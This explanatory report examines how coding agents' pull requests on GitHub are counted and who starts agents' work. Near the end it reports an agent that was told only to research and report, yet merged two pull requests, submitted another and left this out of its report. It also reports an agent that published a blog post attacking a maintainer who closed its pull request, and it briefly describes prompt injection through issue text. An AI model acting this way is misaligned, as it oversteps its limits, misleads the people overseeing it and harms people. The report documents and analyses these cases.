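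Most of those 1.7 million may still have been agents' work. Amplifying reports that Robbes and colleagues checked their own marks by hand and found false positives in only 0.25% to 2% of cases, depending on the kind of mark. If branch prefixes are about that reliable, the stricter rule mostly excluded real agent pull requests. Two careful researchers could publish totals from the same data that differ by 38% because one is more concerned about false positives.

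Co-author lines reveal agents that work under a developer's name, but they are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that users can replace Claude Code's line with any text and turn Cursor's off. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. A researcher tracking that line would have seen Copilot's apparent use rise or fall with each release, even if developers hadn't changed anything.

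The description of a pull request can also contain the agent's signature or a link to the task in which the agent did the work. If Ruth writes a fix by hand and pastes in the description of an earlier agent pull request, a text search will wrongly count hers as an agent's too.

Because each mark misses many of the agents' pull requests, researchers usually combine several. Milanese and colleagues searched for branch prefixes, labels, author and assignee accounts, and commit email addresses. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they kept splitting the period into shorter intervals until the results for each one fit within that limit.

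### How AIDev was built

Most academic studies of agents' pull requests rely on the AIDev dataset, so their results depend on what its searches could find. Li and colleagues ran one search for each of five agents. Their first version contained 456,535 pull requests created up to 22 June 2025. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, extended the dataset to 1 August and more than doubled it, to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers.

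The table shows the searches and how many pull requests each agent contributed. The last column gives the commits that Khosravani and Mockus found for the same agents in an October 2025 snapshot of World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million repositories.

| Agent | Search used for AIDev | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in World of Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Branch beginning "codex/" | 814,522 | 843 |
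| Copilot | Branch beginning "copilot/", plus a check of the account | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | Branch beginning "cursor/" | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87% of the pull requests in AIDev, although OpenAI had released it only eleven weeks before the dataset's cutoff. An average over the whole dataset is therefore close to an average over Codex's first eleven weeks. Claude Code accounts for about 0.5% of the pull requests in AIDev, but by October 2026 it had about 78% of the agent-marked pull requests in Amplifying's count.

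The agents also opened pull requests at different stages of work. Copilot opened a draft for every task, while Codex waited for the user's approval. If Ruth tries both on ten bugs and likes half of each agent's results, Copilot might add ten pull requests to the dataset and Codex five.

Many studies use a smaller, more detailed part of AIDev that covers repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a bookmark). In the August 2025 version, this part has 33,596 pull requests, with their reviews, comments and commits. A later release has 71,677 pull requests from six agents and runs to October 2025, according to *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026). Codex's share of that release is only 49.6%, so two papers that both use AIDev can have quite different mixtures of agents.

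AIDev includes a comparison group of pull requests labelled as human work, but *AgenTag* (2026) found that at least 5% of them disclose help from an agent. The real proportion is probably higher, since not everyone who uses an agent leaves evidence of it. Studies using this data are therefore likely to slightly underestimate the differences between agents and people.

### Marks lost on merging

In the table, Codex has by far the most pull requests but hardly any commits, while Claude Code has the fewest pull requests but a great many commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how developers use the two agents. Codex's work usually arrives as a pull request, whereas Claude Code often commits directly to a project.

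Merging then removes many of the marks on Codex's work. When Tom accepts a pull request, he can have GitHub combine all its commits into one new commit in the main version, called a squash merge, and the new commit may not credit the agent. Someone searching the main version would then find an ordinary commit by a developer, although the pull request still shows the branch name. AIDev has Codex pull requests in 84,704 repositories, but Khosravani and Mockus could identify only 37 of those repositories from commits.

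AIDev's search probably explains part of Claude Code's low count as well. Li and colleagues looked for the co-author line in the text of pull requests, but that line normally goes at the end of a commit message. They would have missed a Claude Code pull request that had the line in its commits but not in its description. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code's commits in 7,102 repositories during AIDev's period, and AIDev didn't include 79% of them.

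Counts can disagree even when researchers look for the same mark. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that a GitHub search for Claude's email address on 20 October 2025 returned about 2.7 million commits. That is three times as many as Khosravani and Mockus found in an archive from the same month. They had removed copies of projects, which can repeat the same commits many times, and their archive is slow to add recent work. *AgentPack* (2025), a dataset covering April to October 2025, falls between the two, with 1.07 million Claude Code edits according to Amplifying.

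### When a signal breaks

In its public Coding Agents Index, Amplifying treats an agent's count as exact if the agent works through its own account, and as an estimate if the count depends on signatures. Estimates in the millions can swing by 30 to 40% between measurements. Amplifying publishes its general method but not its search queries, so outsiders can't repeat the counts.

Vendors' changes have disrupted the Index before. In November 2025 it lost the signal it used to detect Codex, which seemed to have almost disappeared until Amplifying found another signal. Cursor signed almost nothing before February 2026 and then began signing roughly a million commits a month, so its apparent growth that spring was largely due to a change in labelling.

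Something similar seems to have happened in November 2026. In the week to 25 October, Amplifying counted 12,966 pull requests from Copilot and 27,021 from Jules. For the latest week in the December edition of its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the counts were 170 and 9. The agents' account names or other identifying marks probably changed, so the searches no longer found their pull requests. It is unlikely that nearly all the users of two rival products stopped using them in the same month.

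The December text doesn't mention this possibility. It describes Copilot's decline as real and says the agent's numbers have halved since the previous December, but they fell from 45,000 a week to 170, a drop of more than 99%. It calls Jules a "quiet riser", although it gives the agent's latest weekly total as 9. It also says Codex is steady at 135,000 to 155,000 a week, but the table beside this claim shows 286,000. Amplifying used many of the same sentences in its August edition, so it has probably been updating the numbers without revising the commentary. It is therefore safer to rely on the tables, with care, and ignore the commentary.

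These two failures hardly affect the overall share, because Copilot and Jules together made up only about 2% of the marked pull requests in October. The Index depends far more on Claude Code. That month, 30.1% of public pull requests carried an agent's mark, and Claude Code's signature accounted for 23.5 of those percentage points. A change of 30 to 40% in that estimate would move the total by 7 to 9 points. If Anthropic stopped adding the signature by default, the measured share could fall below 7% even if developers didn't change how they work.

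### Detecting agents from how they write

Louis Abraham looked at the writing in 47,464 pull request descriptions instead of the marks. Among descriptions attributed to people, the share that read like agents' work grew from about 1% to about 45%.

Software can detect some unsigned agent work. *AgenTag* tested this after removing the agents' names from the text. Using only titles and descriptions, its model scored 0.85 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many agent pull requests it caught with how often it was right. But the test contained equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people, which makes a detector look better than it would in most real projects.

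Horikawa and colleagues tried the harder version of the task, with 7.8 million commits from 1,226 long-established repositories. In their tests, agents had signed 5.9% of the commits. The best detector ranked an agent's commit above a person's about 86% of the time, but at most a third of the commits it flagged were actually from agents.

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a detector catches 80% of agents' commits and wrongly flags 10% of people's. If agents wrote 59 of 1,000 commits, it would flag 47 of theirs and 94 of people's, so a third of its flags would be correct. If agents wrote 500, it would flag 400 of theirs and 50 of people's, so 89% of its flags would be correct.

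This problem matters less for Abraham's result because his group is so large. If a method wrongly flagged a tenth of human descriptions, those errors alone could not produce a group with 45% of all descriptions. And if the group held only about 1% of descriptions at first, people didn't often write that way before agents became common.

People may have started to, however. Horikawa and colleagues found that human commit messages have also been getting longer, and length is one of the main clues their detectors used. (In a typical repository, the median message from Claude Code has 73 words, and the median human message has 10.)

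The people involved in a pull request sometimes disagree about whether AI wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. It had no agent's signature, and the contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. A dataset that identifies agents' pull requests by their signatures would record it as human work.

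### Why the published shares differ

The main estimates cover different projects, marks and months.

| Source | What it counts | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Agent-drafted pull requests | Public and private repositories | Over 40%, September 2026 |
| Amplifying, monthly count | Agent-marked pull requests | Public repositories in 32 programming languages | 30.1%, October 2026 |
| Amplifying, live sample | Agent-marked pull requests | The newest public pull requests | 17.8%, late November 2026 |
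| AI World | Pull requests with an agent as co-author | One million critical repositories | 10%, May 2026 |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Commits signed by five agents, without Codex | 1,226 long-established repositories | 5.9%, June 2025 to August 2026 |

AI World's figure rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. It covers the projects that other software depends on most, as listed by the Open Source Security Foundation, including Node.js, which runs many websites. In June 2026, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found agents' marks on 17.4% of 7,998 recent pull requests from all of public GitHub. The gap is plausible because an agent may write all of a new hobby app, while Node.js has strict rules and years of existing code. AI World also counts only agents named as co-authors, so it would miss some that other trackers find.

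The series agree more closely on growth than on counts. AI World found six times as many agent pull requests in March 2026 as in September 2025, and GitHub's own count roughly quadrupled over the same months. In projects that had used an agent at least once, Khosravani and Mockus found that agents' share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. A series that misses half of agents' work will still show the right growth rate if the fraction it misses stays constant.

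The differences between the Index's own counts are harder to explain. In its live samples, 32.5% of pull requests had marks in late September, 21% in late October and 17.8% in late November. The last sample contained 1,990 pull requests. If it was random, the usual margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points (twice the square root of 0.178 × 0.822 ÷ 1,990), so chance couldn't have produced 17.8% if the true share were still 32.5%.

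Agent activity didn't fall either. Amplifying's weekly count for Claude Code rose 19% in the four weeks to late November, while the share of sampled pull requests with an agent's mark fell.

The samples aren't really random, though, which may explain why the counts disagree. Amplifying takes the 1,000 or so newest public pull requests at the time of sampling. On 31 October it counted about 207,000 pull requests with Claude Code's mark, which it said were 19.8% of all public pull requests that day. That implies a total of about 1.05 million, or some 700 a minute, so a batch of 1,000 covers about a minute and a half. The whole November sample came from two such batches. If one company's automation opened 200 pull requests in that time, or most American developers were asleep, the result could be far from the day's average.

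Counts over a longer period avoid this problem but still differ. On 31 October, the six tracked agents together accounted for about 266,000 marked pull requests, or 25% of the day's total. The live samples up to that date gave 21%, and the count for the whole of October gave 30.1%. The monthly count leaves out repositories that aren't mainly in one of the 32 languages, and agents may do less in many of those repositories.

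Amplifying's *Languages* (2026) put the same monthly share at 19.4% in August, so the share rose by more than ten points in two months. Some of that rise may come from a change in what was counted. Dividing the marked pull requests by their share gives about 17.5 million public pull requests in August and 30 million in October, an increase of 70%. Between March and September, GitHub's total grew by an average of at most 40% every two months. Public activity could have sped up that much in the autumn, or the Index could have started counting pull requests it had previously missed.

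### Most of GitHub's count is out of sight

In the week to 25 October, the Index counted about 2.1 million agent-marked pull requests. That rate would give about 9 million in a 30-day month, or 8% of the 110 million that GitHub attributed to agents in September. The Index's count was probably lower in September, so the true proportion may be smaller.

Unsigned work in public repositories can't account for the difference. The Index implies about 30 million public pull requests in October, from agents and people together. Even if agents had drafted all of them, 80 million of GitHub's 110 million would be left unexplained. Unless Amplifying has missed a very large number of public pull requests, at least seven in ten of the agent-drafted ones must be in private repositories.

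For the same reason, the public share is a poor guide to GitHub's overall figure. Public repositories account for only about one in eight pull requests, so a doubling of agents' share there from 20% to 40% would by itself raise the overall share by only about 2.5 points. Agents' use could be growing quickly in open-source projects and slowly in companies, or the reverse, and the Index would measure only the open-source trend.

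### What each measure is good for

GitHub's figure is the best available measure of the overall level of agent pull requests, because GitHub can see private repositories and can detect agents in ways that outsiders can't. But nobody else can check the figure, and anyone forecasting it should allow for GitHub changing its definition.

The Index suits questions with a fixed date, and its monthly count is safer than the live sample because a few minutes of unusual activity can't distort it much. Checking each agent separately also helps in judging whether a change in the total is real, since a sudden collapse in one agent's count is probably due to a broken search. A gradual rise in several agents at once is probably real.

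AI World's series is useful to anyone worried about widely used software, where a bad change could do the most damage. Wording studies can help show whether the marks still identify agents' pull requests. If the marked share fell while more and more unsigned descriptions read like an agent's, it would probably be because developers had turned the signatures off.

AIDev is too old and too dominated by Codex to show how common agents are now, but it lists individual pull requests that researchers can read. It also links some of them to the issues they address, and an issue can show that someone asked for the work before the agent began. The detailed part of the August 2025 version has 4,923 such links for its 33,596 pull requests, so for most of them researchers would have to look elsewhere to find out what prompted the agent's work.

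## How can an agent start work that nobody asked for?

A coding agent needs a trigger to start work, which may be a prompt, an assigned issue, a schedule, an alert from another program, or a fault it found while watching a project. The table shows what Ruth would decide in each case and what she would leave to the agent.

| Trigger | What Ruth decides | When | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
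| Prompt | That this bug needs fixing, in as much detail as she likes | Just before the agent starts | How to fix it |
| Assigned issue | That someone should deal with this issue now | Just before the agent starts | How to fix it |
| Schedule | A recurring job, such as repairing failed tests | Perhaps months before | Which faults to fix on each run |
| Event | Which kinds of event need a response, and roughly what response | Perhaps months before | What caused this one, and whether to propose a fix |
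| The agent's own monitoring | What the agent may watch, and sometimes whether to accept each proposal | In advance, then perhaps once per task | What work to propose |

### Prompts and assigned issues

Even a prompt that is only a click leaves little doubt about who chose the task. GitHub's *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) announced a button for individual subscribers whose automated checks have failed. Clicking it makes Copilot investigate the failure, push a fix and request a review. The checks find the fault and the subscriber types nothing, but Copilot starts only when the subscriber clicks.

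The person who describes the work in an issue can be different from the person who decides to assign it to an agent. The restaurant's manager might have written the issue three weeks before Ruth gave it to Copilot, and if he wrote only "booking form broken", the agent has very little information. Since December 2025, anyone who assigns an issue to Copilot automatically becomes an assignee too, according to GitHub (2025). GitHub did this to help developers keep track of their work, but it also leaves a record of who made the decision. Ruth can also assign some security alerts to Copilot, in which case a scanner finds the weakness and she decides to have it fixed.

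### Schedules

Between December 2025 and June 2026, Google, Cursor, Anthropic and GitHub each released a way to write a task once and have an agent run it repeatedly.

In Jules, Ruth would type a prompt, choose how often to run it, and click Submit. Google's *Scheduled Tasks* offers three templates, which the team behind Google's design tool Stitch uses. The first is for making the code faster, "one optimization at a time", the second for finding security weaknesses, and the third for making small improvements to the design. If Ruth sets the first to run weekly, Jules chooses a task each week that serves the aim she chose.

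Other scheduled jobs leave the agent much less to choose. GitHub introduced Copilot automations in June 2026 (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*). The examples in its *About Copilot automations* include drafting release notes every week, and checking each night for failing tests and attempting a fix. Drafting release notes is the same task every time, and although the failing tests vary, each one gives the agent a specific fault to work on. How much of the choice a person kept therefore depends on how broad the prompt was, and we can't tell that just from knowing that a schedule started the work.

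A scheduled agent also runs when there may be nothing worth doing. Codex automatically archives a run if it has nothing to report. For some recurring jobs, OpenAI's *Automations* advises users to explain in the prompt how the agent should decide whether anything is important. Without such an instruction, an agent that has to find one optimisation a week could easily propose a change that saves only a thousandth of a second.

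### From an alert to a pull request

With an event trigger, Ruth picks a kind of event in advance, and the agent starts when another person or program causes one. Copilot automations can start when someone opens an issue or a pull request, or adds commits to one. GitHub's *Trigger Copilot automations with comments* (2026) added a trigger for comments that contain a chosen phrase. Cursor's *Automations* lists more events, including a completed automated check, a new error in Sentry, an incident in PagerDuty (a service that alerts the engineer on duty), and an emoji added to a Slack message.

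Event triggers can let strangers start work. If an agent runs on every new issue, anyone who can open an issue can start the agent. They can also hide instructions for it in the text, an attack called prompt injection. By default, GitHub therefore ignores events from people who don't have permission to change the repository.

Claude Code's version shows how an alert becomes a pull request. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) launched it in April, and the company has since renamed routines "scheduled tasks", although they don't need a schedule. Anthropic gives an example in which a monitoring tool reports errors and Claude proposes a fix. For the booking site, it would work like this:

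1. Ruth saves a prompt telling Claude to investigate each alert and propose a fix. She selects the site's repository and gets a web address and a secret token, which she enters in her monitoring tool. She sets the tool to send an alert there when bookings fail too often.
2. One Saturday night, several customers leave the phone number blank. The errors pass her threshold, and the tool sends the alert.
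3. Claude Code starts a new session in the cloud and copies the repository. It gives the agent Ruth's prompt as its assignment and marks the text of the alert as untrusted data.
4. The agent reads the stack trace, which lists what the program was doing when it crashed, and compares it with recent commits. It writes a fix on a new branch.
5. It opens a draft pull request that links to the alert, and whoever is on duty reviews it.

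As with Sentry's Seer, Ruth had made only a standing decision, and she may have been asleep when the work started.

Anthropic treats a user's saved prompt differently from a decision made on the spot. The agent carries out the prompt as an assignment, but the prompt can't count as the user's approval for anything the agent does during the run. A second model normally allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. If it blocks too many, the run stops and waits for a person.

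Like Claude Code's other pull requests, this one carries Ruth's name. Cursor also opens pull requests under the account of the automation's creator, unless a team administrator gives the automation its own account. Copilot attributes them to the creator too. A reader of the pull request may therefore be unable to tell whether Ruth typed a prompt that night or wrote a rule in the spring. Copilot automations are even harder to study from outside, because GitHub doesn't offer them in public repositories. These limits make it difficult to find out how often each trigger is used.

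### Agents that look for work

An agent can also search for tasks itself. Once Ruth turns on Google's *Suggested Tasks* feature, Jules periodically scans her code for TODO comments, which are notes programmers leave about unfinished work. It proposes a plan for each one it predicts it can handle. Ruth reads each plan and either clicks Start or dismisses it.

Although Jules finds the work, Ruth has more control here than she does with a weekly schedule, because Jules doesn't start a task until she accepts it. If a programmer wrote the TODO comment, the idea also came from a person. But Google's *Continuous AI Overview* suggests that users who get no proposals ask Jules to write some TODO comments, which it will then pick up as tasks. In that case Jules both identifies and proposes the work, and Ruth only accepts or rejects it.

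Cursor's Vulnerability Remediation agent scans code for security weaknesses and patches what it finds. In September 2026 Cursor also released Projects, in which a coordinating agent hands out work to other agents. The user tells the coordinator what to watch. If it is watching a Slack channel for bug reports, for example, it starts work whenever someone posts one.

In *Introducing Projects*, Robbins and Lindh describe an engineer at Cursor who uses a Project to keep the company's interface designs consistent. At first, the engineer reviewed every fix and corrected the bad ones. Now the Project's coordinating agent scans each new pull request, moves reusable pieces of the interface into a shared collection, and adds an automatic check whenever it sees the same mistake twice. The agent decides when the team needs a new check, within the purpose the engineer chose. This is one example from the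 company selling the product, so it shows that such delegation is possible but is little evidence of how well it usually works.

An agent may even write the standing instruction itself. Codex can create its own recurring tasks when a skill (a saved set of instructions) tells it to, so the user who chose the skill may never have written a schedule. In OpenAI's example, a skill for looking after a pull request could have Codex check regularly for new review comments and fix the problems they raise.

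### Autonomy and proactivity

Companies call many of these features "proactive". OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a short guide to Codex, uses the word for an agent that runs at a set time. Bui and Evangelopoulos want a stricter meaning in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026). They call an agent autonomous if it can act without supervision, and proactive if it decides whether and when to act without an explicit prompt.

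An agent can be autonomous without being proactive, and vice versa. If Ruth asks a cloud agent to rebuild the booking calendar and it works alone for six hours, it is very autonomous but not proactive. An agent that only messages her, at a sensible moment, that the site's security certificate is about to expire would be proactive with hardly any autonomy.

They describe three levels:

- **Reactive:** the agent runs only when a developer starts it.
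- **Scheduled:** a schedule or a predefined event starts the agent. It may filter or rank what it finds, but it doesn't learn when a particular developer would want to hear from it.
- **Situation-aware:** the agent continuously follows what is happening in the code and the team. It decides whether to notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change or stay silent, and it learns from the response.

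The second level includes both Ruth's weekly optimisation and her error alert, even though she specified more for one than the other. The levels mainly describe the agent's judgement about when to act, so they are less useful for working out who chose a task.

At the third level, the agent should act only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of interrupting the developer. Bui and Evangelopoulos take this idea from a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz on software that shares the initiative with its user. In slightly simplified notation, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

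E[*U*(*o*; *θ*) | *a*, *s*, *e*] − *C*(*s*, *a*; *θ*)

Here *s* is the developer's current situation, including the code she has open and her deadlines, and *e* is the stream of recent events. *U* is how useful the outcome *o* would be to her, and E is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. *C* is how much an interruption would disrupt her, and *θ* is what the agent has learned about her. Staying silent is one of the possible actions, and the agent chooses it when every other action scores lower.

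Bui and Evangelopoulos give the example of a payment provider that will retire an old version of its service in two weeks. Suppose the booking site takes deposits through that provider. The following invented numbers are in minutes of Ruth's time. A warning saves her 60 minutes if the change affects her site. A draft fix saves 90 if she can use it and wastes 30 if she can't. An interruption takes 15 minutes during an outage and 5 on an ordinary day. Staying silent counts as zero.

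| | Monday: Ruth is dealing with an outage | Thursday: she is working on payments | Friday: she has asked for help with the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 10% × 60 − 15 = **−9** | 95% × 60 − 5 = **52** | 0 − 5 = **−5** |
| Draft a fix | 5% × 90 − 95% × 30 − 15 = **−39** | 40% × 90 − 60% × 30 − 5 = **13** | 90% × 90 − 10% × 30 − 5 = **73** |
| Stay silent | **0** | **0** | **0** |

On Monday the agent has seen only a general announcement and thinks it probably doesn't concern her, so it waits. By Thursday the site's tests are producing warnings about the old version, and it tells her. It doesn't draft a fix until Friday, because on Thursday it doesn't yet know how she wants to make the change.

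Research that Bui and Evangelopoulos cite found that developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption when they were fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes when they were working on security or a program's overall design. Bui and Evangelopoulos acknowledge that findings from real-time work may not carry over to messages that a developer can read later. A pull request is usually such a message, so the time it takes to review a useless one probably matters more than when it arrives.

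### What the audit found

Bui and Evangelopoulos then used public documentation and reputable reporting to rate five deployed products and one published design against their criteria. The table gives the ratings on the three criteria that define the third level.

| System | Level | Weighs the cost of interruption | Can choose silence | Learns from the developer's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
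| Cursor Background Agents | Reactive | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Copilot coding agent | Scheduled | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Jules | Scheduled | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Cursor Automations | Scheduled | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| Claude Code Routines | Scheduled | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| LangChain Ambient Agents (a design, not a product) | Situation-aware | Partly | Yes | Yes |

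All five deployed products were at the first two levels. Their documentation didn't describe weighing how disruptive an interruption would be or treating silence as an option. They did have many ways to start, and all five could reach a developer without her opening a separate tool.

Both authors work at Google Labs, which develops Jules, so they have an interest in the kind of product they recommend. But they don't seem to have favoured Jules, and may even have rated it too low. Google says that when users dismiss a suggested task, Jules uses this to improve later suggestions. That sounds like at least partial learning, though Google doesn't explain what changes after a dismissal.

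The paper is a proposal and presents no measurements, so it doesn't show that situation-aware agents would save developers time or produce better pull requests. To test that, researchers would need a record of what an agent noticed and chose not to mention. Without one, they can't tell whether an agent that stayed silent used good judgement or noticed nothing.

### Products released since May 2026

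Newer products and documentation weaken the audit's verdict on silence. Cursor now advises users to set a standard for when an automation should open a pull request, comment or "do nothing". With such a rule, an automation can find a possible change and decide not to propose it, which is close to how Bui and Evangelopoulos define the option of silence. But the user writes the rule, and it concerns whether the change is good enough, so it doesn't help the agent recognise that Ruth is in the middle of an outage.

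Some coding tools can now also learn from use. A Cursor Project records how its user likes work done and shares this with all its agents. Constantin reported in October that Copilot automations can now learn from their results and suggest changes to themselves, which developers have to approve.

None of these companies describes an agent that considers how disruptive an interruption would be, so that part of the verdict is still correct. GitHub's *New tools for open source maintainers* links to a feature called Event Streams, which lets an agent sleep until there is work and wakes it "as soon as there is". This saves the agent from checking constantly, but it doesn't time the interruption to suit the developer.

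Cursor Projects comes closest to the third level because its coordinator monitors several sources, learns preferences and starts work without a prompt. Most other products are still at the second level.

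## How much of the work do agents really start?

People probably still chose most of the tasks behind agents' pull requests in 2026, but nobody has measured this directly. In the closest study, Chung and Hassan reported that agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests made with Copilot, Devin and Cursor. That figure mostly reflects how these tools sign their commits, and it provides very little evidence about who decided on the work.

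### What Chung and Hassan counted

The researchers took the 29,585 pull requests in the detailed part of AIDev that had been merged or closed. For each one, they looked up the account behind the first commit (the "initiator") and the account that merged it (the "approver"). They counted an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot or if its username contained a word such as "copilot", "devin" or "codex", and as human otherwise. Each pull request was merged by a human account, merged by an automated account, or closed without a merge. Combined with the two kinds of initiator, these three outcomes made six scenarios.

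| Tool | Completed pull requests | Who made the first commit, by this method |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,862 | An agent, at least 96% of the time |
| Devin | 4,229 | An agent, at least 96% of the time |
| Cursor | 1,299 | An agent, at least 96% of the time |
| Codex | 20,857 | A human, at least 95.6% of the time |
| Claude Code | 338 | A human, at least 95.6% of the time |

Chung and Hassan call the first three tools "collaborators", which take the initiative, and the other two "assistants", which let people direct the work. They treat the Claude Code result as tentative because the sample is small.

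### One bug, two labels

When Ruth assigns the phone-number issue to Copilot, the fix counts as agent-initiated because Copilot makes the first commit. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), Copilot's commits list the person who assigned the task as co-author, but Chung and Hassan's method ignores co-authors.

If she pastes the same issue into Codex, the first commit comes from her account and the fix counts as human-initiated. In both cases, she has read the same complaint and made the same decision. The label is even less helpful when a Saturday-night alert starts Claude Code while she is asleep.

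| What happened | Who chose this bug | First commit normally from | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth assigns the issue to Copilot | Ruth | Copilot | Agent-initiated |
| Ruth pastes the issue into Codex | Ruth | Ruth's account | Human-initiated |
| An alert starts Claude Code at night | Nobody; Ruth set the rule | Ruth's account | Human-initiated |

One of Chung and Hassan's checks suggests that the labels depend on whose account is used. In 34 repositories that used tools from both groups, they classed as agent-initiated 97.1% of the pull requests from collaborators (Copilot, Devin and Cursor) and 0.3% of those from assistants (Codex and Claude Code). They take this as a sign that initiation depends on the tool's design. It probably does, but the part of the design that matters is whose name goes on the commit. Otherwise, the same projects would have had to let the collaborators choose nearly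 all their own tasks and the assistants almost none.

The dates are even stronger evidence that agents weren't choosing the work. More than 90% of the pull requests come from the spring and summer of 2025, when Copilot worked only on tasks that a developer gave it. Chung and Hassan counted just 23 of its 2,862 pull requests as human-initiated. If initiating means deciding that the work should be done, humans probably initiated nearly all of them.

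The measure would also give a misleading trend. Copilot, Devin and Cursor made 28% of the pull requests in the study. In the week to 25 October 2026, they made only about 7% of those that Amplifying counted for the same five tools, because Claude Code had grown so much. Anyone repeating the study on those pull requests would probably conclude that agents had become far less likely to initiate work. But by then several companies had released schedules and event triggers, which let agents start without a prompt.

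### Who merged the work

The study is more informative about merging. Automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests, 0.24% of all those merged. An agent made the first commit in 14 of them and a human in the other 40. Most of the 40 were Codex pull requests, which is consistent with projects merging automatically once the tests pass. The merging account was typically a general automation account rather than the coding agent itself.

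Chung and Hassan set aside the 33 that a person had already reviewed and treat the remaining 21, or 0.07% of the whole sample, as an upper bound on merges that agents authorised. That figure may have been about right in mid-2025, but the true number could be higher because an agent can merge through a person's account.

At Bashi AI, a London start-up with three engineers, agents came to routinely merge pull requests through a person's account. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the company's Claude Code sessions. In less than three weeks in autumn 2026, his GitHub account merged 317 pull requests, excluding those from dependency bots. Agents had issued the merge command for 262 of them and had set another 24 to merge automatically. Chung and Hassan's method would count all 317 as human approvals.

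Manji's account also approved 86 pull requests in that period, all through an agent. He had made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agent. "I kept no record of which was which," he writes, and GitHub didn't record it either.

Manji also describes an agent that clearly did start something nobody had asked for. On 19 August, the agent, which was supposed only to research and report back, merged two pull requests and then submitted a new one to replace another. Its report didn't mention this, so Manji found out from a routine query. None of the company's agents had its own GitHub account, so the replacement pull request would have looked like a person's idea.

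Chung and Hassan also found that 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests went through a review stage, whereas 76.5% of Codex's went straight to a merge. A pull request enters the review stage as soon as someone requests a review, and Copilot automatically requests one when it finishes, so the difference isn't good evidence that people check work more carefully when an agent initiates it. Projects also have different rules about review, and in the 34 repositories that used both groups of tools, the contrast partly reversed. Chung and Hassan had to drop 42% of the Copilot pull requests, many because the dataset stored only the first 30 events for each, so the longest discussions are missing.

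### Do agents take weekends off?

Most people work less at weekends, but one might expect agents to carry on as usual if they were finding their own work. Amplifying compares the average number of agent-marked pull requests per weekend day with the average per weekday. The table shows its results for two periods in 2026, both starting on 11 May.

| Agent | Weekend change, to 26 August | Weekend change, to 28 October |
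|---|---|---|
| Copilot | −22.7% | −22.1% |
| Devin | −17.1% | −11.1% |
| Cursor | −14.9% | −11.1% |
| Codex | −10.7% | −7.2% |
| Jules | −1.3% | −1.6% |
| Claude Code | −10.5% | +1.3% |

To turn these percentages into a share of work that people started, we would need to know how much less work people start at weekends. Suppose they start 60% less, and agents working without them don't slow down. Copilot's 22.1% drop would then mean that people start about 37% of its weekday work. If people start only 30% less, the share is about 74%. The same method would imply that people start none of Claude Code's work, which can't be true, because developers use it by typing prompts.

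A drop at weekends doesn't prove that people chose the tasks. If a company sets an agent to run whenever someone opens an issue, the agent will have less to do on Saturday because people open fewer issues then, even if nobody picks its tasks.

Steady weekend work doesn't prove that agents chose their tasks either, since many people program as a hobby. People can also leave tasks for agents to do later. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), a Perl maintainer describes a tool that keeps a queue of "missions" and can work through it while he sleeps. An agent with a queue like that could open a pull request at 3am on Sunday for a task a person picked on Friday afternoon.

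Claude Code's figure also changed too quickly to be a good guide to who starts the work. Unless Amplifying revised its earlier counts, the shift from −10.5% to +1.3% means weekend days averaged about 11% more pull requests than weekdays between late August and late October. Developers are unlikely to have made such a large change in how they choose tasks in nine weeks. A few very busy users or an error in Amplifying's estimates could more easily explain the shift.

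### Two agents that went looking for projects

Two accounts that drew attention in February 2026 do seem to have belonged to agents that found their own tasks. One of them, crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to an issue labeled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. Because of the dispute, we know far more about this agent's instructions than about those of most agents.

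Shambaugh had found the improvement himself. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had described the solution and measured the gain, which took him longer than making the change would have. He left the coding undone so that a new programmer could learn from it. The project also required a human to be involved in new code contributions. So a person had defined the task in detail, but he had meant it for another person. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the particular machine and wasn't worth making.

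The person running the agent came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a later post in Shambaugh's series, quotes the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find bugs in science-related open-source projects, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to set its own recurring reminders to look for repositories, submit changes and respond to issues. The operator mostly sent short messages such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

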